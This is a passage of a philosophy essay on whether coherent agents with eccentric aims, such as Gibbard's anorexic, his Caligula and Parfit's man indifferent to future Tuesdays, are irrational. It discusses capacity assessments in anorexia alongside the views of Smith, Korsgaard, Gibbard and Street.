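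Some critics also think the reasoning is circular. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* sets out both the case for pathological values and the complaint that assessors presume incapacity because of the diagnosis itself. If the only evidence that a value is pathological is that the patient has anorexia and refuses food, every patient who refuses will lack capacity, whatever she says in the assessment.

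Judges have faced the same difficulty. *Anorexia nervosa and capacity*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, describes a 2023 English case about a patient who understood that she might die. English law requires a person to be able to weigh relevant information, and the judge, Mostyn J, held that she could not weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating more. He wrote that "there is nothing to put on the scales objectively in favour of starvation". But Gibbard's woman would give great weight to her figure. Excluding it because it has no objective value applies a substantive standard of what is worth wanting. The judge may be right about that standard, but it is not a neutral test of whether someone can weigh information.

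One response is to add another procedural requirement. Van Elburg and colleagues discuss Goldberg's proposal that patients should also be able to give a coherent narrative of their illness. Miller Tate replied that patients with severe and enduring anorexia would easily meet this requirement, because the values that define their illness make the narrative coherent. This is in effect Gibbard's objection to full information, applied to a clinical test of coherence.

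Harcarik, Kim and Millum prefer to test whether a patient can value things properly. They divide this ability into having values, having access to them, reasoning with them and acting on the result. A severely depressed patient who doesn't care whether he lives or dies may lack values. Someone who wants an injection but is so afraid of needles that nothing else counts for her lacks access to her values, and a patient's fear of gaining weight might have a similar effect. They would judge that a person lacks capacity on these grounds only if the impairment is substantial and comes from a dysfunction of the mind or brain. They require a dysfunction in order to protect people whose values are merely unusual.

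This seems better than judging values by their origin, since it explains what has gone wrong in the patient's thinking. But Gibbard's woman would pass, because she has values, knows what they are, reasons with them and acts on them.

Jennifer Hawkins's proposal, which Harcarik and colleagues also discuss, could give a different result. Hawkins would let assessors find that a person lacks capacity when there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own good and she has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Applying this to a coherent patient means judging her mistaken about her own good even though she would endorse her choice on reflection. That judgment rejects, at least for medical purposes, the theories of a person's good that Rawls and Brandt defended.

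Yager, Gaudiani and Treem argue that a few patients with anorexia keep the capacity to decline further treatment, even when they know they will die. They limit the proposal to adults over 30 who have persistently tried good care. *First, do no harm* disputes it, partly because malnutrition can affect the brain and partly because psychiatrists without special expertise might carry out the assessments. The patients Yager and colleagues describe are not much like Gibbard's woman. These patients have concluded that treatment won't work and that they have suffered enough, and someone could think that without valuing thinness.

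### How psychiatrists judge these cases

Surveys suggest that many psychiatrists already go beyond the neutral test. For *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2008), Tan, Doll and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,322 senior psychiatrists in the United Kingdom, and 686 replied. The questionnaire described Mandy, a patient who could understand the risks intellectually. Seventy-two percent agreed that anorexia almost certainly compromised her competence to refuse treatment. About 85% disagreed that doctors should not use compulsory powers when a patient clearly believes that the advantages of anorexia outweigh the disadvantages.

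Takimoto gave physicians in three countries the same case of a patient refusing treatment. The last column shows how many of the physicians who thought she had at least some capacity would respect her refusal.

| Country | Full capacity | Diminished capacity | No capacity | Would respect her refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (53 physicians) | 6 | 35 | 12 | 7 of 41 |
| United Kingdom (85) | 12 | 46 | 27 | 30 of 58 |
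| United States (85) | 13 | 42 | 30 | 37 of 55 |

The physicians all read the same description, so they disagreed about how to judge the patient, not about what the patient was like. Among the British and American physicians, 77% of those who judged that the patient lacked capacity said pathological values were important in such assessments, compared with 57% of the others. This fits the suggestion that part of the disagreement is about values. But only a quarter of the Japanese physicians replied to the survey, and all the figures are about doctors' opinions, so we can't learn from them whether patients would keep their values after reflection.

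### Why clinical evidence can't show whether she is possible

If researchers found that every patient with anorexia had a false belief or conflicting values, the finding would be important for treatment. But it would not show that Gibbard's ideally coherent anorexic is impossible, because he stipulated that she has neither.

Finding a patient who passed every test wouldn't show that she was ideally coherent either, because assessors ask only whether someone's abilities are good enough for a particular decision. Harcarik and colleagues point out that most people are bad at reasoning about risk, and we still let them make their own medical decisions. A patient who passes might have a conflict that nobody has noticed, or might change her mind if she could vividly imagine the life she is giving up.

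Anyone who wants to show that Gibbard's woman is impossible would have to argue that her preference commits her to something that conflicts with it. Such an argument might start from Mulkerrin's interviews, in which all eight interviewees connected thinness with discipline, control or achievement. Perhaps nobody can care that much about her figure without caring about something of this kind, which starving would eventually destroy. But this would have to be true of every possible agent, and it seems easy enough to imagine someone who simply prefers how she looks now and cares about nothing else as much.

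## 1994 to 2013: the convergence claim and the ideally coherent Caligula

Showing that nobody could be like Gibbard's anorexic requires an argument that holds for every possible agent. Michael Smith and Christine Korsgaard each offered such an argument in the 1990s. Smith thought that all agents would want the same things if they were fully informed and reasoned well. Korsgaard thought that consistency requires anyone who values anything to value humanity in everyone. In 1999 Gibbard answered Korsgaard with the ideally coherent Caligula, a ruler whose only aim is that other people suffer.

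### Smith's convergence account

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith proposed that you have a reason to do something in certain circumstances if and only if every fully rational agent would want to do it if they were in those circumstances. These agents serve as advisers rather than examples to copy. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith describes a man who wants only pleasure and freedom from pain. A chocolate tempts him, although an apple would be better for him in the long run. His ideal version would eat the apple. But if the actual man could resist the chocolate only by causing himself a lot of pain, the ideal version might advise him to eat the chocolate.

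Smith took most of his conditions for full rationality from Bernard Williams. Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that the agent must have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly, which includes imagining the options properly. Smith added that she must be free from depression and similar conditions, and care about making her desires coherent and justified. These standards are all procedural, so they don't directly exclude Caligula's aim.

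Smith counted tastes among a person's circumstances, so he could prefer beer and still agree that he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar if he preferred wine. He couldn't treat Caligula's preference this way without admitting that anyone who loved torture would have a reason to torture. Sobel explains the difference using Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard disliked spinach but was willing to eat it in any situation where he liked it, whereas he opposed being cruel even in a situation where he wanted to be. According to Sobel, full convergence requires all rational agents to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and to share all their ideals, including those that have little to do with morality. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring how they look, while others treat fashion as a matter of taste, and it is hard to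 see which of them is reasoning badly.

### How unifying desires could lead to agreement

Smith's main addition to Williams's conditions was a process he called systematic justification. In this process, we ask whether adding a more general desire would support our specific desires and make the whole set more unified. In an example from Parfit, a man helps flood victims only if they live within a mile of his home. A general desire to relieve suffering would support the help he already gives, and would also lead him to help people a mile and a quarter away. Smith thought such changes made a person more rational. He wrote that systematic reasoning "creates new underived desires and destroys old" (quoted in Overton's 1996 review).

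But the demand for unity doesn't determine which general desire to adopt. The man could unify his concerns equally well around a general desire to look after everyone within a mile. Caligula has nothing to unify, because he has only one ultimate desire and it is already very general. Overton also sees no obvious reason why people must include all their arbitrary desires in the process. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, denies that rational deliberation has to involve this process at all.

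Smith therefore relied on moral argument as well as unity. He thought rational people desire what they believe to be desirable, so if good arguments led them to the same beliefs about what is desirable, their desires would converge too. He was optimistic because moral arguments had ended some deep disagreements, and he thought the best explanation for this was that people were discovering moral truths.

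Sobel replies that many of those arguments succeeded for other reasons. Some were addressed to people in no position to object, and others relied on religious authority or on a moral vocabulary that both sides already shared. Smith would need historical cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Even those would be weak evidence about Caligula, since most people start with some sympathy for others.

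### If fully rational agents disagree

Smith accepted that if fully rational agents would not converge, there are no reasons for action at all. He had two arguments for making reasons depend on agreement. The first was that people who argue about reasons must be talking about the same thing, whereas on Williams's view each person would be talking about reasons relative to himself. Sobel answers that two people can argue about whether a particular agent has a reason to do something. If they argue about Caligula, they are both talking about what Caligula would want after proper deliberation.

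Smith's second argument was that a person's actual desires are arbitrary, and that arbitrary facts can't by themselves give anyone reasons. But here he assumed what he needed to prove, since subjectivists believe that desires we could rationally lack do give us reasons.

It is also hard to accept that one possible dissenter could deprive everybody of reasons. On Smith's view, if Caligula is possible, nobody has a reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream they like over one that disgusts them. Sobel suggests that Smith should have said only that we have reasons wherever all rational agents would agree, even if they disagree about other things. That is an improvement, but Caligula would still deprive us of any reason to relieve other people's pain. In *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, Lenman argues that morality doesn't need this kind of agreement, and that we can be committed to morality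 without expecting every rational agent to accept it.

Smith now agrees that his 1994 argument for convergence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with coherent beliefs and desires. To deny that one of them is an ideal reasoner because he started from bad premises, Smith would already need to know what is desirable, which the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to settle.

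In 1994 Smith tried to exclude some dissenters by accusing them of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now thinks he failed to explain what these faults are without presupposing which desires are right. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* similarly argues that he had no adequate answer to Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal.

### Korsgaard's argument from valuing anything to valuing humanity

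Korsgaard's argument doesn't depend on a prediction about where deliberation will lead. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she asked what gives morality its authority over us when its demands are hard to meet. Her answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons.
2. They find reasons in their practical identities, which are descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a parent or a teacher.
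3. A person can give up any one of these identities, but someone who had none would have no reasons at all.
4. People need practical identities because they are human, that is, because they are creatures who reflect and need reasons. So anyone who takes the reasons from such an identity seriously must value their own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, which means that one person's reasons can also be reasons for others.
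6. So anyone who values their own humanity must value everyone's.

Korsgaard based the fifth step on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a language only one person could understand is impossible. She thought that reasons, like the meanings of words, are something people share. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You can carry on, but you can't hear his question as mere noise. You would think that someone tormenting you had a reason to stop, and Korsgaard thought you must therefore recognize that the stranger gives you a reason to stop.

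### Gibbard's Caligula

*Morality as consistency in living* (Gibbard 1999) describes an emperor, Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He is fully informed, plans well and passes the other usual formal tests. He ranks his options by how much suffering they cause, so his preferences can't be circular. Unlike the Tuesday man's, his ranking doesn't change from day to day, so a trader can't exploit him by waiting. He can even accept that anyone else with his power should do the same, including someone holding him prisoner.

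The case is a counterexample to the step from valuing something to valuing humanity. Caligula values suffering. He needs reason to plan tortures, but he can value it only as a means, as a painter values her brushes. He would take a drug that destroyed his reason and made him a more effective torturer.

Korsgaard can't use the public nature of reasons to show that Caligula must value his victims' humanity if he doesn't value his own. He can accept that reasons are public in the sense that others can understand them. A goalkeeper can see why a striker should shoot to the left without having any reason to help her score, and Caligula can likewise see why his prisoners should try to escape. Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that their reasons are also reasons for him. But if reasons are public in this stronger sense, Caligula's reasons should also be reasons for his prisoners, who would then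 have some reason to help him torture them. Korsgaard could answer that his cruel aim doesn't give him a reason at all, but only if she has already shown that he must value humanity.

### The Kantian reply

A Kantian can ask Caligula why suffering is worth pursuing. Korsgaard would reject the answer that suffering is valuable in itself, because she doesn't think anything has value independently of valuers. The only answer left seems to be that suffering is worth pursuing because he has chosen it. He must then regard his own capacity to choose as a source of value, and so as valuable.

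She accepted that the Mafioso's code of honor gives him real obligations, but thought that if he reflected far enough, he would find a deeper obligation to give up his way of life. In the same way, Caligula would seem coherent only because he had stopped reflecting too soon.

This reply isn't convincing. Even if Caligula's choices make things valuable, it doesn't follow that his capacity to choose is itself valuable. A queen can make someone a knight without being a knight herself. Caligula could also say that suffering is simply what he cares about, and that he needs no further reason. Korsgaard would say that his reasons must eventually rest on his humanity, because he couldn't ask for reasons without it. But he can depend on a capacity without valuing it for its own sake.

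In *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018), Walden looks for a middle position between Kantians and Humeans. He points out that people's actions depend on more than their personal values and the features common to all practical reasoning. Someone who sees a line at a museum usually joins the end without considering pushing past, because he has internalized the norm of queuing. Walden thinks features like this may help determine which judgments about reasons are correct for a person. An actual tyrant who grew up among other people might then have some reasons that don't come from his own values. But the Caligula example only requires a possible agent, and a possible agent could lack those features.

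### Smith's desires to help and not interfere

From about 2009, Smith developed a new argument that all ideal agents share certain desires. In its 2013 version, Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, starts from what it is to be an agent. He borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals without getting caught, but there is no comparable standard for pebbles. An agent forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to get what it ultimately wants. So a good agent knows the world and realizes its desires in it, and an ideal agent would be able to do both across a wide range of circumstances. The argument then goes roughly like this:

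1. These two abilities can conflict. Suppose a woman wants, for its own sake, to believe that her son is honest. If she is perfectly good at getting what she wants, she will believe it whether or not it is true. If she is perfectly good at knowing the world, she will believe it only if it is true.
2. A strong desire not to interfere with her own pursuit of knowledge would prevent the conflict and make her more coherent. So an ideal agent must have this desire.
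3. Being ideal now includes doing what one can to remain ideal later. So an ideal agent also wants to keep these abilities in the future, and not to interfere with her future use of them.
4. She can't directly control what she will believe or desire later, just as she can't directly control what other people believe or desire. It would be arbitrary to protect her own future abilities and not theirs.
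5. So every ideal agent wants to help everyone to have these abilities, and not to interfere with anyone's use of them. These desires override all her others.

Smith still held that an agent's reasons depend on what an ideal version of the agent would want. An ideal version of Caligula would want not to interfere with other people, so Caligula has a reason not to torture them. His prisoners could fight back, because the requirement not to interfere doesn't protect desires that someone can satisfy only by interfering with others.

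The argument would also count against other eccentrics. Parfit's original Tuesday man arranges agony that he will desperately want to avoid when it comes, so he frustrates his own future desires. Gibbard's anorexic destroys all her future abilities by starving herself. Other people would then have to choose between helping her to survive and not interfering with her refusal to eat. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, argues for a presumption against interfering when the requirements to help and not to interfere conflict.

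But the altered Tuesday man, who won't mind the pain even on Tuesday, doesn't frustrate any future desire. As Davis notes, Smith's requirements concern people's rational capacities, not their well-being. So if the pain doesn't damage the man's abilities, Smith can't say, as Parfit wanted to, that the man should avoid the agony because of how bad it is.

The new argument supports less agreement than Smith originally wanted. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith says he was wrong to require agreement about reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Ideal agents all want to help and not interfere, but otherwise they can live as they like. This answers Sobel's complaint about ice cream, because people can now have a reason to choose a flavor they like even if rational agents disagree about other things. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) still defends two moral principles that people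 have to weigh against each other.

### Objections to Smith's later argument

Michael Bukoski doubts that an ideal agent must try to remain ideal. A good missile doesn't preserve itself, since its purpose is to hit a target and explode. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, replies that a missile must keep working until it has finished its task, and that agents never finish theirs. Caring for one's family, unlike telling a joke, is never complete. That may be true of most ultimate desires, but someone might have only one, to save her child's life, and it isn't obvious that she would be a defective agent if she used up all her strength to do it.

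Moving from concern for your own future to concern for other people is harder to justify. Smith says it would be arbitrary to distinguish between them, but a follower of Hume can say that caring more about your own future needs no justification. Bukoski objects that Smith has not shown why it doesn't matter that your future self is you and other people aren't.

Lindeman thinks Smith can avoid this objection by appealing to agents' dependence on one another. You might someday need any other person's help, so only a desire to help everyone and interfere with nobody guarantees that you won't harm someone you will need. However, Caligula could get the same protection from a narrower desire to spare anyone whose suffering would damage his own abilities. Since he knows all the relevant facts, he would know whom to spare, and he would still harm others.

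Bukoski also argues that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. An ideal agent can be a perfect example of an agent, as someone might be a perfect burglar, or it can be the fully rational adviser whose desires determine our reasons. Lindeman replies that an adviser who lacked the desires of a perfect agent might undermine her ability to find out what is desirable, and would then be right only by luck. This gives her a good reason to protect her ability to learn, but it doesn't show that she must also care about Caligula's prisoners.

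David Enoch objects more generally to theories like Smith's and Korsgaard's. As *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* explains, he denies that we can derive authoritative norms from the nature of agency alone. Suppose Caligula admits that he is a poor agent by Smith's standard. He might be happy to be a "shmagent" instead, something very similar to an agent but without that standard. After all, learning that you are a poor burglar doesn't give you a reason to become a better one. Enoch has since examined Smith's version of the theory in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*.

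Smith can answer that Caligula's reasons depend on what his ideal version would want, whether or not the actual Caligula cares about being a good agent. But a subjectivist could reasonably ask why that version's desires should count as Caligula's own. The ideal version doesn't care about the one thing Caligula cares about, and its concern for other people comes from Smith's standard of agency, not from anything Caligula wanted.

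### How an expressivist can call Caligula mistaken

None of these arguments seems to show that Caligula is incoherent. Gibbard's norm-expressivism already allowed people to call a coherent agent irrational, and in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) he developed a version of it based on plans. On this account, thinking that something is the thing to do means planning to do it. People can make plans for situations they will never be in, including being somebody else. If you plan not to torture anyone in the event that you are Caligula, with all his power and desires, then you think Caligula ought not to torture, even if you agree that he is perfectly consistent.

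Steve Daskal objected to this account in 2009 with the example of Mortis, a psychopath who prefers to murder and trusts only the advice of an idealized version of himself who also likes murder. As Kurth explains the objection in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (2014), you have to put yourself in Mortis's position to plan for being him, and from there you couldn't see what is wrong with murder. Daskal concludes that your plan for being Mortis must be to murder, so you can't call him mistaken.

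Kurth grants that murder is the thing to do if you are Mortis, but replies that we can assess people as well as their plans. Gibbard thought that we learn from one another how to live, so we need some idea of whose judgment to trust. Knowing the facts and thinking calmly can't be enough, because Caligula may do both. Gibbard therefore also required a normal mental constitution, which Mortis lacks. When we talk among ourselves, we can give Mortis's judgments no weight and call them mistaken, even though we couldn't persuade him that they are.

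"Normal" here means statistically normal, which is awkward because if most people were like Caligula, he would be normal and we would not. Kurth mentions this problem, and the possibility that "normal" refers to what is normal in the actual world, but doesn't settle the matter. He also concedes that murder is the thing to do for someone in Mortis's position, which most people want to deny.

An expressivist probably doesn't have to concede this. If you were exactly like Mortis, you would presumably murder people, but that is only a prediction about what you would do. You can still plan now not to murder, even for the case in which you want to, just as Gibbard opposed cruelty even for the case in which he wanted to be cruel. Kurth considers this answer but isn't sure it works, because Gibbard wrote so little about planning for such extreme cases.

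Daskal also objected that we and Mortis would not really disagree if each of us planned correctly given our own mental constitution. The simpler answer avoids this objection too, because you and Caligula have conflicting plans for the situation of being Caligula, in which he plans to torture and you plan not to.

Someone who plans in this way rejects Grounding. Another expressivist could accept it by planning to pursue whatever she would coherently want in each possible situation, including Caligula's.

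Street thinks Caligula is making no mistake, but Kurth suggests that she could adopt a similar account and call him mistaken. It isn't clear that she could, because a Humean constructivist thinks Caligula's reasons depend on his own values, not on the plans of the people who judge him.

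## 2008 to 2012: Street's case for accepting coherent eccentrics as rational

Sharon Street thinks that a coherent Caligula would have conclusive reason to torture people, and that the rest of us would still have good reason to stop him. She set out the theory behind this view in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), and in 2009 defended the man indifferent to future Tuesdays.

Street's theory starts from the judgments people make about reasons. Her 2008 article defines a fact as a reason for an agent, A, when the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons" (quoted in Guardo, *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*). For Street, passing this test makes the fact a reason. Unlike Enoch's watch, which detects the time, the test doesn't detect a right answer that was already there.

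### Failing by one's own standards

*Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a blog post about Street's article, explains the test with the example of a student who judges that she has reason to become a doctor. No medical school will admit her without chemistry, but she insists that she has no reason to study it. She is wrong about chemistry by a standard she set herself when she decided in favor of medicine, so you can see her mistake without having any opinion about whether medicine is worth doing.

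A traveler might say that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that flying is the only way, and that she has no reason at all to board a plane. Street thinks nobody could hold all three judgments while keeping them clearly in mind. Sebo (2009) explains in *What is Constructivism?* that, on Street's view, such a person is failing to be a rational agent at all, rather than merely being mistaken about her reasons.

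Street can therefore explain why subjectivists should require coherence as well as good information, which Sobel's reply to Enoch left open. She thinks that accepting a reason to take the necessary means is part of judging that you have conclusive reason to do something. She requires coherence for this reason, not because it is a good thing to have.

The test also takes account of facts that the agent doesn't know. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy course, reconstructs Street's argument for this. Applied to the traveler, it goes roughly as follows:

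1. If she judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome, believes that flying is the only way and attends to the matter, she will judge that she has a reason to fly.
2. If flying really is the only way, then by her own lights she has a reason to fly, even if she believes there is a train.
3. So the judgment that she has a reason to fly withstands scrutiny from her other judgments.
4. So she has a reason to fly.

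The handout's main objection is to the last step. Suppose the traveler thinks her brother has conclusive reason to get to Rome. In her view, he then has a reason to fly, but her opinion doesn't give him one. Her opinions can determine her own reasons only if we assume that each person's reasons depend on that person's own standards. Street denies relying on any assumption about what reasons people have, but the handout seems right that she does. This doesn't help anyone who wants to exclude the eccentrics, though, because the assumption doesn't favor any particular values.

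Street contrasts judgments about reasons with desires, by which she means passing conscious wishes. For example, a man who will die unless surgeons amputate his diseased leg can wish both to live and to keep the leg, and neither wish shows that the other is mistaken. But if he values his life, he has a reason to have the operation, whatever he wishes.

In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), Street adds that valuing is more complicated than wanting a donut. For example, someone might experience the fact that a friend lent her a car two months ago as counting in favor of doing the friend a favor today. Walden complains that Street doesn't say which other complicated attitudes qualify, so valuing could include nearly everything that influences a person's behavior.

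Despite this vagueness, the contrast affects who counts as an eccentric. Caligula has a reason to give an order that will cause suffering only if he regards the suffering as counting in favor of it. A mere urge to hurt people isn't enough. By this standard, the fictional patient Emma, who doesn't want to die but can't make herself eat, wouldn't count as an eccentric, whereas Gibbard's anorexic would.

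### When an agent's judgments conflict

The handout also describes Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason both to eat the chili in front of her and to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Because eating it would kill her, each judgment is mistaken by the standard of the other.

Street settles such conflicts by asking which judgment is more deeply the agent's own. This depends on how strongly the agent holds it and how close it is to the center of her web of judgments. Beth presumably cares more about her life than about one lunch, so she has conclusive reason not to eat the chili. If neither judgment is more deeply the agent's own, there may be no right answer, although Street suspects that many apparent dilemmas come from a lack of knowledge.

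*Applications in Metaethics* objects that giving priority to the deeper judgment is a further assumption about reasons. Street replies that we are asking about Beth's reasons, not somebody else's, and that Beth's strongest and most central values are, in an important sense, who she is. The handout answers that this replaces one assumption with another, because one can still ask why a person's identity should determine her reasons.

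This test protects strange values as firmly as ordinary ones. In the comments on *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)*, the blogger imagines Mark, a surgeon who has worked all his life to help the sick. Someone offers him a large sum to botch an operation, with very little legal risk. Accepting would conflict with nearly everything else he values, so the test counts against it. If a man who has devoted his life to cruelty gets a chance to do good, the test counts against the good deed for the same reason. Caligula is the extreme case because he has no other ultimate aim that could conflict with his cruelty.

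### The Tuesday man at war with himself

In her 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street asks readers to imagine an eccentric in full detail before calling him irrational. Parfit described the Tuesday man in a single paragraph, so it is natural to fill the gaps with ordinary human psychology and picture a normal man who will scream on Tuesday and has foolishly failed to think about it. In a reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Chappell says that Street distinguishes two ways to fill in the missing details.

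In one version, which fits Parfit's own wording, the man's preferences reverse at midnight. In effect, he works against himself until Tuesday begins and then tries to undo what he has done. Chappell says it is almost as if a new agent took over the man's body every Tuesday.

*The Politics of the Self* describes creatures who, at each brief moment of their lives, care only about what is happening at that moment. The Tuesday man is much less divided, since he normally looks after his own future. But on Monday, he treats his Tuesday self as a separate person in whom he has no interest.

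The man's judgment in favor of the Tuesday operation passes Street's test on Monday, when it fits everything else he values, but fails on Tuesday, when it doesn't fit the judgments he then holds. He makes no mistake by his own standards on either day, and a defender of time-slice rationality could say the same.

Street can agree that the man does something terrible on Monday. He is arranging agony for someone who will beg for it to stop, which looks a lot like torturing another person. But she argues that we should distinguish moral reasons from what an agent has most reason to do overall. An act can be cruel, and so morally wrong, even if nothing the agent values gives him a reason to avoid it. Our sense that the man's plan is wrong therefore doesn't show that he is overlooking a reason of his own.

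Moral disapproval probably does not explain the whole reaction, though. Most people would think the Tuesday man foolish as well as cruel, because he is the one who will suffer.

### Indy, who never minds pain on a Tuesday

Street's other version of the man, whom she calls Indy, avoids the conflict because his preferences stay the same all week, including Tuesdays. Perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he has a regular psychological cycle in which he feels detached from any pain one day in every seven. Chappell compares this to a Buddhist monk distancing himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy feels the pain but stays calm, so he doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. He is just as unconcerned when he anticipates it on Monday or remembers it on Wednesday.

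If Indy prefers a very painful operation on Tuesday to a slightly painful one on Wednesday, even a hedonist could find that preference reasonable, because the Tuesday operation causes Indy more pain but less suffering. The numerical model of the Tuesday man was based on the assumption that 10 units of pain are worse than 1 on any day, which may be false for Indy.

### Chappell's third version

Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to pain on Tuesdays as such. If Indy were locked in a dungeon where he couldn't keep track of the days, he might notice that he had stopped minding his pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His indifference doesn't depend on any belief about the calendar. He has the ordinary preference to be in pain at times when it won't make him suffer, and because of his odd constitution, those times happen to be Tuesdays.

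To find out whether it is irrational to care less about pain because it falls on a Tuesday, we have to hold everything else equal, including how the pain feels. Chappell therefore describes a man whose psychology is the same every day and whose preferences refer explicitly to Tuesday. This man needs to know what day it is. If he wrongly believes that it is Wednesday, his pain will feel as agonizing as it does on any other day. He gets a choice between two sessions in an experience machine, which can give him the complete experience of suffering:

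- **Tuesday:** intense suffering. The operators may brainwash him into thinking it is Wednesday, or find some other way to stop him from distancing himself from the pain.
- **Wednesday:** moderate suffering.

Someone who is really indifferent to future Tuesdays will, by definition, choose the intense suffering. Chappell argues that whichever option Indy chooses, the result is bad for Street. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane, but he turns out to care about suffering on Tuesdays after all, which had never been an issue because he could always ignore the pain. If he chooses Tuesday, he is truly indifferent, but his detachment no longer explains why, since the machine will make him suffer. Chappell thinks Indy then looks as irrational as Parfit's man always did.

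| | The man at war with himself | Indy | Chappell's man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the indifference | The pain will fall on a Tuesday that is still to come | A psychological cycle that coincides with Tuesdays | The pain falls on a Tuesday, under that description |
| Does he mind the pain when it comes? | Yes | No, unless the machine prevents his detachment | Yes, if he thinks it is another day |
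| Do his preferences reverse at midnight? | Yes | No | No |
| Which session does he choose on Monday? | Tuesday | Either answer is a problem for Street | Tuesday |

### What Street could answer

Street could say that Indy would choose the Tuesday session and has reason to choose it. Her definition implies this as long as the choice fits his other judgments. She would have to give up the claim that a detailed description makes real indifference to Tuesdays look sane, but she doesn't need that claim to show that Indy is coherent. Chappell relies on the intuition that Indy is irrational and doesn't look for a contradiction in Indy's values.

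She could also ask for more detail about Chappell's man. Suppose somebody proves to him, while he is in agony, that it is Tuesday. If the news calms him, his suffering depended on a deception. If it doesn't, he knows that it is Tuesday and still desperately wants the pain to stop, so his attitudes conflict again. It is harder than it first appears to imagine someone who suffers intensely, knows what day it is and consistently doesn't care. One commenter on the post agreed that Chappell's version seems irrational, but added that the story leaves readers a lot to fill in.

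This would only partly answer the objection, because Chappell's man knows about the deception when he chooses on Monday. He chooses to be deceived into intense suffering when he could have had moderate suffering, and that still sounds crazy.

Street could try to explain that reaction much as Sobel explains our intuitions about cruelty, by saying that we are used to people who hate agony on any day. Chappell could reply that he is judging how bad the agony is for the man who feels it, and that the man's opinion of Tuesdays doesn't make it any better.

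Chappell seems right that Indy is a poor defense of the Tuesday man, because Indy's choices look sensible only if he doesn't suffer. But Chappell's dilemma doesn't refute Street's definition unless we add the premise that everyone has a reason to avoid intense suffering, which she denies.

### Caligula's reasons and ours

Street defended her verdict on Caligula more fully in reply to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that realism must be more plausible than its rivals because it alone can support the conviction that torture is wrong always and everywhere. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post about this exchange, summarizes Street's answers.

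Street points out that probably no real person is as coherent as Caligula. One commenter on the blog suggested that psychopaths are real Caligulas, but enjoying cruelty isn't enough to make someone a Caligula. A sadist who also wants to have friends or stay out of prison may already have reasons to stop.

Street also thinks that Caligula's reasons would seem less counterintuitive if we could imagine him in full and vivid detail. This is less convincing for Caligula than for Indy. Indy seemed saner once we learned that pain on Tuesdays doesn't make him suffer, but no similar detail about Caligula could help, since he wants his victims to suffer and they do. More detail might make him seem less like a wicked man and more like another kind of creature. That could make it easier to believe that his reasons differ from ours, but his orders would be just as horrible.

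Street's remaining answers are stronger. Caligula's reason to torture people doesn't give anyone else a reason to help him. When a bystander judges that a prisoner's terror is a reason to free him, that judgment withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other values, so on Street's theory she has that reason. She doesn't have to weigh it against Caligula's wish to hear screams, because that wish doesn't matter by her standards.

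We may condemn Caligula, and we would be within our rights to stop him by force. But we can't persuade him by argument that his aim is mistaken, because he values nothing we could appeal to. Realists also claim that Caligula himself has a reason to stop. Street's theory can't accommodate this claim, and whether that makes the theory false is a further dispute.

### Why human beings mostly agree

If no values are compulsory, one might wonder why people agree about reasons as much as they do. Street (2010) argues in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* that constructivists should explain their view in terms of a practical standpoint, the point of view of a creature that already values things. In a passage Guardo quotes from this paper, Street attributes similarities in human beings' reasons to "contingent similarities in people's evaluative starting points and circumstances",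 and so to a shared human nature.

Natural selection helps to explain why people begin with many of the same values. Ancestors who treated their children's hunger as a reason to feed them would generally have left more descendants than those who didn't. If people today made their values coherent, they might well end up with similar ones. But if our species had evolved differently, its members might have started with other values and had very different reasons, without making any mistake.

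On this view, Convergence is false as a claim about all possible agents, but something like it may be roughly true of most actual people. Even this isn't guaranteed, because two people with slightly different values might move further apart as each becomes more coherent. Walden notes that if someone doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays or about other people's suffering, and can coherently stay that way, Street has no grounds for saying that this person has a reason to avoid that pain or relieve that suffering.

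Street also uses our evolutionary history against realism. Suppose a realist accepts that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. If that influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about reasons that she believes in, our values would match them only by luck, and most of our judgments about reasons are probably wrong. The realist might answer, as Parfit did, that natural selection favored our ancestors for their ability to respond to reasons, much as it favored cheetahs for their speed. But this is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one explains the facts better. On her account, certain judgments led our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, and would have done so whether or not they were true independently of what anyone valued.

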